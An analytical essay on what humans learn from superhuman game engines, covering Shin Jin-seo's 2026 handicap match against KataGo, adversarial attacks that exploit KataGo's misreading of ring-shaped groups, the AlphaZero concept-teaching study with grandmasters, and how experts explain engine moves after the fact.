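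Chess players had been checking their openings with superhuman engines for years, so they had already discarded many of their worst ideas. Go professionals had to do this all at once after 2017. Carlsen changed his play less than they did, adding early h-pawn advances and unusual castling, because AlphaZero had largely confirmed the main openings in chess.

Part of the contrast between Go and chess may come from how researchers measured improvement. The Go studies found gains mainly in the opening. Bilalić and colleagues scored chess games only from move 11, after the part that players prepare most thoroughly, so they could have missed an improvement there. The games they collected include the earlier moves, and scoring those would give a fairer comparison with Go.

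## Has a decade of study made engines predictable?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the engine he had trained with for years. Shin could run KataGo on his own computer, whereas Kasparov had no games by the rebuilt Deep Blue to prepare from and Lee Sedol had only AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui. Shin won the match 2–1, with the advantage of two handicap stones at the start of each game. Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* quotes him as saying that nobody can beat an engine on even terms at this point.

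### The terms

In a two-stone game, Black has two stones on the board before White plays, as if White had passed on its first turn. KataGo, playing White, also received only half a point of komi instead of the usual 7.5 or so. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts Shin's head start at about 17 points, and other reports put it at 18.5.

Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organisers intended the handicap stones and extra time to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

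They also left KataGo's handicap mode off, as the American Go teacher Nate Morse explained to Lantz in *go lives*. KataGo's developers trained this mode by matching copies of the engine that searched a lot against copies that searched little. The stronger copies learned to play complicated moves that a weaker opponent would probably answer wrongly. Without this mode, KataGo chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, even when KataGo is 18 points behind.

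Few people expected Shin to win the match. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the news agency Yonhap, reports that people in Go thought even one win would be a success. According to 羊城晚报, Shin had told reporters that in practice he had beaten the engine with three stones but never with two. Morse reports that the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90 percent of the casual online games in which it gives professionals two stones.

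If Shin's chance in each game had been 10 percent, he would have won at least two out of three only about 3 percent of the time. The FineArt games allow a minute per move, while Shin had five hours. The forecasters were probably relying on a record that understated his chances, though three games are too few to tell by how much.

KataGo's own win rate was no better a forecast. At the start it put Shin's chance of winning at 99 percent, which is roughly how often Black would win if KataGo played both sides. But Shin had lost every practice game from the same starting position.

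### The third move

KataGo surprised Shin on the third move of game 1 with a three-space high approach. An approach is a stone placed near a lone enemy stone in a corner, to contest the corner before the opponent can secure it. Players usually leave a gap of one or two points. KataGo left three and placed its stone on the fourth line, where it put little pressure on the corner.

Shin told the Yangcheng Evening News that the move was completely unexpected. He said that everything he had prepared was useless after two moves and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart.

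Morse recalls Shin saying in an interview that he took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him rather than play its best moves. He therefore defended too much at first. Later he felt that he had fallen behind his plan and attacked too hard in the centre. At move 90 he made a small mistake, and after KataGo's reply he had to kill a white group to stay in the game. Hong Min-pyo, the South Korean national team's head coach, was commentating and immediately said that a win was almost impossible for Shin. Shin failed to kill the group and resigned after 245 moves.

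The third move had looked so strange to Morse as he watched that he, too, assumed the handicap mode was on. With the mode off, he says, KataGo almost never plays there. Its choice of which moves to examine is slightly random, so the move could have come up by chance, but he considers this "astoundingly unlikely" and has no other explanation.

Two people who knew KataGo well saw one odd move and inferred that the engine had been set up to play tricks, much as Kasparov had inferred from one quiet bishop move that Deep Blue understood danger. The inference was reasonable, since the handicap mode exists and plays moves like this one. Shin could not check it during the game, but he didn't need to, because the move had not cost him the game and he could have gone on trying to protect his lead. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which also draws on Yonhap, reports that KataGo's estimate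 of his chances stayed at 99 percent until move 70, although his lead in points was already shrinking by then.

### A quarter of the board by move 53

*알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) reports that Shin used a strategy in game 2 that he had been preparing for more than a month. He steered the lower right corner into the flying knife, one of the longest joseki that professionals still play. The sequence lasted until move 53 and filled nearly a quarter of the board. When it ended, Shin's win rate was still 99 percent, and KataGo had much less open space in which to catch up.

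Morse says that even professionals who have studied the flying knife for years make mistakes in it, but that Shin knew KataGo's answers by heart. KataGo played 27 of the first 53 moves, and Shin must have had most of them in his preparation. He could predict so many because he had chosen a sequence in which most replies are forced, and had looked them up beforehand.

Morse thinks KataGo played into the sequence because it predicted that the fight would be too hard for a human, as its program doesn't account for people memorising joseki. That would make sense in handicap mode, which assumes a weaker opponent. In normal mode, KataGo assumes that its opponent will find the right replies anyway, so Shin's knowledge of the sequence was no reason to avoid it.

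Shin had less control over the rest of the game. By move 160 his lead was down to about six points. He then attacked a large white group in the centre and cut it off from its neighbours. This raised his lead to eight points, but his win rate fell from 99 to 98 percent because the position had become more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the win rate dropped as low as 89 percent. Shin said afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing. He found the right sequence and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

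KataGo changed its opening again in game 3, this time to an ordinary corner move, and Shin answered with another. Both sides mostly took territory. At move 80 Shin attacked and built a large framework from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. There was no big fight, and he won by 11.5 points.

| Game | Result for Shin | Moves | Points lost from an 18.5-point start |
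|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 17 July | Lost by resignation | 245 | All of them |
| 2, 19 July | Won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 3, 21 July | Won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

In game 3 Shin lost about 0.06 points per move, or about seven points in total. Morse found no move he would call a mistake, and thinks Shin gave up some of those points on purpose to simplify the position. Morse doesn't believe that Shin could have held KataGo close in a game with no handicap and no komi, even though komi is also about seven points. In such a game Shin would not have had the 18-point lead that let him give up points for simpler positions, and would have had to fight for points in the open positions he was avoiding.

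### Fewer predictions or better ones?

A player who is far ahead doesn't have to foresee the engine's moves if few of them can threaten the lead. In an example with invented numbers, Shin has a 3 percent chance at each open decision of missing a KataGo reply that loses him the game. Over 40 such decisions, he would survive 30 percent of the time (0.97^40). If he closed off the board and left only 15, he would survive 63 percent of the time without being any better at foreseeing a particular reply.

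Game 3 and the first part of game 2 fit this description well. Shin had also said after game 1 that he thought he could hold on to the end if he was still about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game, which is a plan for keeping a lead rather than outguessing KataGo. But the flying knife required many correct predictions, even if he had made them at home, and the fight in the centre, which he started himself, required more at the board. Live in the Future's account, in which he gave up tactical fighting after game 1, therefore oversimplifies how he played.

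Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, which had only 20 seconds a move. This is one teacher's opinion, and it would surprise most players. But he says calculating well is not enough. Shin may read out two lines correctly and see that one leaves him ahead by about nine points and the other by eight, without being sure which is which. KataGo is much better at judging such positions. In an even game, many of these small misjudgements add up to a loss. With a large lead, Shin could pick the simpler line and accept that it might be a point worse.

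The blog also claims that Shin, who is known for agreeing with KataGo unusually often, won by playing as little like it as possible. Shin lent this some support by saying that copying engine moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he had learned to build the board in his own style. But nobody seems to have published how often his moves in these games matched KataGo's. The answers he had memorised for the flying knife were KataGo's own, and someone who loses 0.06 points a move must be playing nearly as well as the engine. He differed from it mainly in the kind of position he aimed for.

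Shin correctly predicted one of KataGo's habits. He said engines are "too perfect" because they don't gamble on unlikely moves, even when behind. A trick works only if the opponent answers it wrongly, and KataGo's normal search assumes a good answer, so tricks score badly. A human professional 18 points behind would have tried them. Shin could therefore expect KataGo to lose slowly if he gave it nothing to attack, even though he didn't know where it would play next.

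Having a copy of the engine doesn't always let people predict its next move either. During the match, people ran KataGo at home with more simulations and longer thinking times, and their copies preferred different moves at some points later in game 2. The longer searches are enough to explain the difference, though some of these people found it suspicious.

### A group that a beginner would have saved

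According to 羊城晚报's report on game 2, when an engine starts a fight or leaves one of its weak groups undefended, professionals assume it has calculated what comes next. They then avoid the fight or leave the weak group alone, which is usually wise. But from 2022, researchers showed that KataGo can leave a group undefended because its evaluation misses the danger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without playing good Go. The program let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. It then surrounded the ring from the outside and gradually filled the last empty points next to it. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save, and lost all of it at once.

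*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes one of these games. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin with a move that someone who had been playing for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the ring. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that engines of this type have trouble judging ring-shaped groups. Such groups hardly ever occur in normal games, so KataGo would have had little chance to learn about them from self-play.

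Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the method from the program's games and used it without computer help to beat a KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server. A professional who has never heard of the ring would see KataGo not respond to the threat and probably assume that there was a clever answer, but Pelrine knew there was none.

Strong players had little reason to suspect such a basic mistake, since an engine that beats every professional should avoid errors that a beginner would avoid. But KataGo's developers knew roughly where such mistakes might be. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an earlier post about training KataGo on a famously hard Go problem, mentions large fights and unusual shapes as two weaknesses of modern engines. The ring is an unusual shape in a large fight. Even so, finding the mistake took a program that played huge numbers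 of games against KataGo.

### Have the repairs worked?

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with rings to its training. Morse says the obvious attacks are now "sort of patched" and that anyone who tries the old method will fail, but he gives no figures.

The existing figures are less encouraging. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences by training a new attacker against each.

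| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo trained on positions with rings | 91% |
| KataGo trained in repeated rounds against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Morse may still be right about the old method, because a defence can stop the attack it was trained on and fail against a variation. KataGo has also kept training in the two years since these tests. It is unclear whether a person could find a working variation against the current version without a program's help.

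Shin did not use the ring in 2026. Morse thinks Shin could have tried it, but that it would have been "lame" because the point was to see him play real Go.

Experts can catch some of KataGo's smaller errors without any special attack. In commentaries on his own title games, Shin has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he believes are wrong and named the moves he thinks are correct. But experts can also see errors that aren't there. Morse once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself and concluded that one side had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the engine's data and found that its search had included the move all along. That side was already losing by a point or so, and KataGo had played toward the clever move because it was the most complicated way to continue.

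A player facing a ring has to believe that KataGo really is ignoring a threat any beginner could see, whereas Shin would have done better to treat the third move of game 1 as merely odd. Even with ten years of engine games to go by, neither he nor Morse could tell the reason for that move. Shin's study had taught him how KataGo behaves in general and which long sequences it will follow to the end.

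Some of that knowledge may soon be out of date. Morse has heard that the sponsors want to repeat the match every year, and that next time they may turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo search during its opponent's turns. It would then play the kind of gamble that Shin relied on it to avoid. Shin can practise against that mode, which is also public, but he practised for this match too, and his preparation for game 1 covered only two moves of the game.

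## Can grandmasters learn to find moves they had missed?

Shin Jin-seo memorised KataGo's answers to one long joseki before their match, whereas Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas they could use in positions they had never seen. For *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that seemed to be missing from human chess, showed four grandmasters examples, and tested the players on new puzzles. The grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing the examples and 24 of 51 afterwards. They probably learned something, but the study can't show that they learned the ideas the researchers meant to teach.

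### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues looked for M−H, the part of the machine's chess knowledge (M) that lies outside human knowledge (H). Probes for human concepts would miss it, because they can find only what M and H share, such as the concepts that McGrath and colleagues found in AlphaZero.

Their best-known example of M−H is AlphaGo's move 37. That is debatable, since by his own account Fan Hui quickly saw its point.

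They give three possible reasons for an engine's superhuman strength. It may compute more, reason in new ways with knowledge people already have, or have knowledge that people lack. They set computing power aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge". By this broad definition, an engine has superhuman knowledge even if it only uses a familiar idea where no person would think of it.

### From AlphaZero's search to a concept

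Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task, and they assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's network. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they took two versions of it 75 Elo points apart. By the Elo formula, the stronger version should score 61 percent against the weaker one. They then searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the two versions' policy networks preferred different moves.

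AlphaZero's tree search supplied examples of good and bad plans. For each position, the team took the line that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with lines that the search had rated lower. They ignored lines with nearly equal ratings, because AlphaZero's choice between them could have been arbitrary. Then they looked for a list of weights v such that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the list after t moves of a rejected one. Many lists of weights satisfy this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, ignoring minus signs. Most of its weights are zero, and the rest pick out the activations that set AlphaZero's plan apart. (The condition also needs some minimum gap, or a list of nothing but zeros would satisfy it.)

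As an invented example, suppose a layer has only three activations. At one point in the preferred line they are 2, 5 and 1, and at the same point in the rejected line they are 2, 3 and 4. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give the preferred line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 3, so they satisfy the condition. But the weights 0, 0 and −1 also satisfy it, with scores of −1 and −4. One comparison isn't enough to choose between these two sets of weights, so the team also used rejected lines that departed from AlphaZero's plan at later moves.

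Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the team reversed the inequality, so that the score had to be lower along AlphaZero's line.

In a position that illustrates one of the resulting concepts, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan takes many moves and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

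### Removing the useless and the familiar

Many of the directions were useless or represented ideas that players already had. The team first kept only the concepts they could teach to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this earlier version to imitate the finished version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Only 2.4 percent of the candidate concepts passed.

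After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students trained on a concept's examples also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was more general than the concept.

To test whether the concepts were new, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In layer 19, the activations contained 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so the extra directions arose inside the network. The team then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of games separately. They kept a concept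 only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the closer match no matter how many directions the team used. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

The novelty test compares what people and AlphaZero play, not what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea well but avoid it because it looks too risky against a strong opponent, and the test would still count that idea as new.

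### The lesson

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the early version of the study from 2023, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held a world championship title of some kind. Kramnik had already compared copies of AlphaZero for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one of the four knew its play well. The team has not revealed who got which score.

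Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test, and no two players had the same concepts. They first spent two hours solving puzzles at home. Then they had an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line and some of its variations. Finally, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The team split the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players which puzzles belonged together. The players wrote down their reasoning, and the team marked a right move with wrong reasoning as wrong.

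| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 15 in the fourth row may be a misprint. The 2023 version gives that player's final score as 44 percent, or 7 of 16, and the 2025 table still lists the gain as six percentage points.

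### A bishop that takes two moves to reach e3

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail as an example of successful teaching. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

In one of the puzzles the grandmaster missed, he or she chose 9.Be3, which brings out a bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5. Black attacks the bishop with 9...h6, and it goes to e3 after all. The only difference is that Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

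That difference decides whether a queen sacrifice works several moves later. Black castles, and play continues 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4 Ng4. The knight's move uncovers an attack on White's queen by the bishop behind it. White takes the knight anyway with 13.hxg4, Black's bishop captures the queen, and White's bishop recaptures. White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which are worth two points less by the textbook values. White stands better if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is then exposed, but is lost if the pawn is on h7.

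In another puzzle on the same concept that looks quite different, AlphaZero plays the quiet 21.Qd2. In one continuation it later sacrifices the b-pawn, even though that pawn stands in front of its own king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but said that aiming for the pawn sacrifice was "not natural".

Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. In both, they see a quiet move that improves a piece and prepares an unusual long-term sacrifice. They also measured how the concept relates to named chess ideas and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but both are common in ordinary chess. A grandmaster who solved a later puzzle on this concept may have recognised the pattern or just found a good quiet move.

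The players solved more puzzles after the lesson for eight of the 13 concepts, the same number for three and fewer for two. The 2023 version gives an example of a failure, in which the grandmaster found 33.g4 in one puzzle but missed 18.a4 in another. AlphaZero's network links the two moves, but to a person they are pawn advances on opposite sides of the board. The method finds a direction in the network but doesn't produce a description of it, so nobody could have told the player what connected the moves.

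### Could it have been luck?

With so few puzzles, the second set might have been easier by chance. Because the team split the puzzles at random, we can calculate that if the lesson had made no difference, an improvement as large as the one from 13 to 24 would occur about one time in 60.

However, the result depends heavily on one player. Grandmaster 1, who began with zero out of 12, accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions, and a player who starts that low is likely to do a little better next time anyway. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, and a random split would produce an improvement that large about one time in nine. Leaving out the most successful student after seeing the results is a harsh test, but it shows how thin the evidence is.

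The evidence for improvement is much weaker than the study's own test suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the average seven standard errors above zero. That standard error doesn't fit their other figures. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and these changes must add up to a gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes were as close together as possible, the standard error would be about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still unlikely to be chance.

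Schut and colleagues themselves call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

### Did they learn the concepts or the test?

Luck is easier to account for than the order of the tests. The players always took the new puzzles after the lesson, so anything else they learned during the study would also have raised their scores.

The grandmasters could have learned, for example, that the natural move was usually wrong. Their own move had failed in three quarters of the first puzzles, and they then spent an hour looking at AlphaZero's strange alternatives. To use invented numbers, suppose a grandmaster's first choice matches AlphaZero's move in 25 percent of the puzzles and their second choice matches it in another 45 percent. By always giving their second choice instead, they would improve from 25 to 45 percent without learning any of the concepts.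 That is nearly the whole gain in the study.

Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but argue that top players search for non-obvious moves all the time, so a few strange examples should affect them less than weaker players. That is reasonable for chess in general, but even a world champion doesn't expect the obvious move to be wrong three times out of four.

The team had a good way to check for this but used it only on the networks, comparing students that studied a concept with students that studied random positions. There were too few grandmasters for a useful separate comparison group, but each player could have served as their own comparison. A grandmaster could take the first test on six concepts, study AlphaZero's lines for three of them, and then take new puzzles on all six. If scores rose equally on the three unstudied concepts, the player had learned how to approach the puzzles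 rather than the concepts themselves. This would have taken more of each player's time, which was already the main limit on the study.

Another problem is that the study counted an answer as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is fair where only one plan works, as with the queen move to c1. But AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will find the best replies, while people also consider what a tired or hurried opponent might miss. The 2023 version includes an AlphaZero move, 58...g4, that was wrong in practical terms. A grandmaster who rejected it for that reason would lose a point, even though the decision was sensible. Players may have scored better after the lesson partly because they stopped answering as they would in a real game.

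### A missing idea or weaker calculation?

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, argues that the grandmasters probably didn't lack any concepts. According to the post, people often know an idea and notice it in the position, but reject the move because they overlook something further on. In the bishop puzzle, every grandmaster knows that provoking a pawn to move can be worthwhile. To see that it is worthwhile here, a player has to find the queen sacrifice and correctly judge the position after it, which AlphaZero does better because it calculates better.

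The objection is strong for that puzzle. Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea of provoking a weakness is old, and the solution to another puzzle in the 2023 version, 31.Qa1, depended on calculation. Comparing players of different strength also makes it hard to separate knowledge from calculation, because the two tend to improve together. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites research showing that people plan further ahead as they become more expert.

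But weaker calculation can't explain why the scores rose, because nobody gets better at calculating by looking at AlphaZero's lines for an hour. If the gain is real, the grandmasters must have changed which moves they considered or how they weighed them. Schut and colleagues similarly speculate that people have fixed habits about which ideas matter in which positions, whereas AlphaZero combines ideas more freely. On that view, the grandmasters already knew the ideas and learned to use them in new positions. Schut and colleagues would count this as learning superhuman knowledge, while on the Lichess post's view the grandmasters had known the idea all along, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a concept.

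The team could still test part of it by asking players to list the moves they are considering before they calculate anything. A player who lists 9.Bg5 and then rejects it had the idea but misjudged what followed, while a player who doesn't list it never thought of it. The grandmasters' written reasoning may already show which of these happened for many puzzles, but the team has withheld the individual answers for privacy.

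Extra time would also help to separate the two. Given an hour per puzzle instead of ten minutes, a player held back by calculation should solve more puzzles even without a lesson, while a player who never considers the right move will probably spend the hour calculating the wrong ones. The team could also let players check their chosen lines with an engine that never suggests moves, which would remove most of the advantage in calculation.

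### What has followed

No other team appears to have repeated the study with human players. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or most of its games, so outsiders would need another engine to repeat it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to the free engine Leela Chess Zero, which makes this possible.

A repeat might also try adding explanations to the examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues in which people could not reliably work out a rule from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases once they had a written definition. The grandmasters had only examples. They are far better at reading chess positions than ordinary volunteers are at learning artificial rules, but they might still have improved more if someone had been able to tell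 them what to look for.

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to produce such descriptions with language models. They took 100 positions from master games and had Stockfish continue each one from its best move and from a weaker one. A language model then had to state an idea that was true in the good continuations and false in the bad ones, written as a rule that a computer could check. Press and Golubev tested the rule on positions the model had not seen. Some of these were near misses, where the player began with the best moves, then made a weaker one and lost the advantage.

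Near misses expose rules that fit the examples by accident. For example, the rule that Black has a pawn on d6 separated the good continuations from the bad ones, but it was also true in the near misses, so it could not explain White's advantage. Press and Golubev scored each rule by its accuracy on whichever group of positions it handled worst. When they only asked Anthropic's model Fable 5 for ideas, its average score was 0.031 out of 1. When they had it first use 200,000 positions to collect rules that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and then choose from that collection, its average rose to just 0.296, the best result for any model. Teachers who relied on these descriptions would often teach something false.

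Press and Golubev asked 15 titled players to choose between pairs of explanations, but didn't teach them anything. Over 232 choices, the players preferred the explanation with the higher score 61 percent of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50 percent. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study called some of its ideas "clever" and "very nice", but these results are a reason not to read too much into that praise, since a player can enjoy an idea without being able to tell where it works.

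(Press and Golubev also mention a 2026 study by Cui, Ling and Ng that turned engine lines into written plans and tested whether people could use them when the opponent replied differently. That is closer to teaching, though it concerns plans for particular positions.)

Near misses would also make a better final test for grandmasters. The queen sacrifice in the bishop puzzle already comes in two versions: it works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses with the pawn on h7. A player who had understood the idea would give up the queen only with the pawn on h6, while one who had merely learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero would give it up in both versions.

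## When an expert explains an engine's move afterwards, is that understanding?

Experts seldom stay puzzled by an engine's move for long. Fan Hui needed about ten seconds to see a purpose in AlphaGo's move 37, and Kasparov reportedly found a deep reason for a Deep Blue move that a bug had caused. Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that after move 37 he and other DeepMind staff were "discussing and rationalizing" AlphaGo's plan. A strong player can find some reason for almost any move, so finding one is only weak evidence that it is the right reason.

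### What a right explanation should do

An explanation can be accurate in its details and still leave out why a move works. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) gives a position in which Black's queen checks the white king from h4. The king has to go to g1, and Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2 with check. This moves the rook out from between the two queens, so Black can take White's queen next. A language model asked to explain the queen check wrote that the move made the queen active and built a mating attack. Its verdict was right and its statements were defensible, but it didn't mention the rook capture.

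Someone who believed this explanation could not predict Black's next move or say when the check would be wrong. If White's queen were not on that diagonal, the rook capture would no longer win it, but the check would still make Black's queen active. "It makes the queen active" would also fit many checks that lose the game, so the same person might have explained a blunder just as readily.

These tests check whether a reason for a move holds up on the board, not how the engine chose the move. An engine like AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most, and the program may contain nothing that corresponds to an expert's idea of an attack. Press and Golubev make the same distinction about their scores for chess explanations, which measure whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones. A player who only wants to improve can ignore how the engine chose.

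### Why AlphaGo gave up points when ahead

Experts' explanation of one pattern in AlphaGo's play does well on these tests. When it was ahead, AlphaGo sometimes played moves that gave up points for no visible return. According to Wikipedia's article on the match with Lee Sedol, commentators thought move 167 of game 2 was an obvious mistake that gave Lee a chance.

AlphaGo's training counted every win as +1 and every loss as −1, so a win by half a point was worth as much as a win by fifty. In an invented example, AlphaGo can play a safe move that leads to a win by 0.5 points or, rarely, a loss by 1.5, or it can start a fight that leads to a win by 10.5 points or a loss by 9.5. The table gives the fight two chances of success. Its last column adds a bonus of 0.01 for each point of the average margin.

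| Move | Chance of winning | Average margin | Value from winning alone | Value with bonus for points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe move | 97% | 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Risky fight | 90% | 8.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Nearly safe fight | 96% | 9.7 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

AlphaGo would choose the safe move over either fight, even though the nearly safe fight lowers the chance of winning by only one percentage point and gains more than nine points on average. A professional might well choose the nearly safe fight, because people can miscount a close position by a point or two and like a larger lead as insurance.

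One of AlphaGo's makers explained that the program chose moves to maximise its chance of winning. An Younggil, a Korean 8-dan professional who annotated the match, suggested that a slack-looking move from AlphaGo might be better read as a declaration of victory. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point in their first game. On this explanation, the small margin is very little evidence of how close the game was.

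The explanation lets a spectator predict that AlphaGo will give up points when it is well ahead but not when the game is close. The tournament engines that Cerioli and colleagues studied did give up points far less often in close positions. A spectator can also predict desperate tries by the losing side. Losing by fifty points counted the same for AlphaGo as losing by half a point, so when it was behind it could give up points for a small chance that its opponent would make a mistake. Its strange moves late in game 4 against Lee fit this explanation.

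A slack move shows only that AlphaGo estimates it is winning. After its mistake at move 79 of game 4, AlphaGo still estimated, wrongly, that it was ahead, so a spectator who took each odd move as a sign that it was winning would also have been wrong.

Commentators can also overuse the explanation by finding a danger that each slack move removes. If two moves both win 99.9 percent of the time and one scores two points less, AlphaGo has almost no reason to choose the better one, so it may give up the points without gaining any safety. A commentator can check by playing the larger move and having an engine search for a reply that causes trouble. If there isn't one, AlphaGo played the slack move because both moves were about equally likely to win, not because it was safer.

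KataGo behaves differently because its search also rewards points, though much less than winning, and the reward levels off for large leads. In the table's example, the reward is enough to make the nearly safe fight the best choice, but not the risky one. The reward also helps KataGo choose between moves when it is far behind. At the start of its games with Shin Jin-seo, it estimated its chance of winning at about 1 percent, so win rate alone would hardly have distinguished between reasonable moves.

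Commentators could explain AlphaGo's slack moves more easily because they could find out what the program was built to maximise, but nobody could look up the purpose of move 37 in the same way.

### Reasons that arrive with the result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to find an event more predictable once we know it happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People rated the ending they were told as more likely than other people did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The ending they were told also changed which facts in the account they thought were relevant.

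A Go commentator is in a similar position after a game. The board holds dozens of stones, and knowing who won affects which of them seem to matter. David Silver says move 37 made a "beautiful pattern in the middle of the board" that ended up winning the game. But KataGo rates several other moves about as highly, so any explanation of why AlphaGo *had* to play there assumes an advantage over those moves that KataGo's ratings don't show.

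Fan Hui explained that the move worked together with the black stones already on the board. That may well be true, but it is hard to test, because much the same reason could be given for P7, the move Redmond thought more normal, which would also have supported black stones. To help another player, Fan would have to say which arrangements of stones make the fifth-line shoulder hit better than P7 and which make it worse.

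David Wu, KataGo's developer, doubts that anyone can usefully put the long-range judgement behind move 37 into words. He thinks most explanations would satisfy people's curiosity without telling them anything real. Professionals could still acquire that judgement by playing and reviewing many games with an engine. A professional who played the shoulder hit in the right positions and avoided it in the wrong ones would understand it better than a commentator who explained it fluently, even if the professional could only say it felt right.

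For the same reason, commentators' admissions of ignorance are useful evidence. Redmond made his admission about move 37 during the game, before he knew the result. Professionals' praise for the games AlphaGo played against itself is harder to use as evidence. Shi Yue told DeepMind that the games were "like nothing I've ever seen before", and Gu Li called them incredible and said players could learn many things from them. Both knew who had played the games, and neither explained the purpose of any particular move in these remarks.

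### Would they have explained a blunder?

Hebbar and colleagues ran a similar test on language models rather than human experts. They gave each model a chess position and a move, and asked it to explain the move as an instructor would to a club player. Stockfish rated each of the 265 moves as clearly good or clearly bad, and 41 were bad.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled 39 of the moves bad, but only five of those were. Picking 39 moves at random would have caught about six. The model described the other 36 of the 41 bad moves as sound or did not evaluate them. With access to Stockfish and other chess tools, it identified all 41 and wrongly labelled only two good moves bad. Hebbar and colleagues attribute this to the model reading the engine's evaluations, not to an improvement in its own ability to judge moves.

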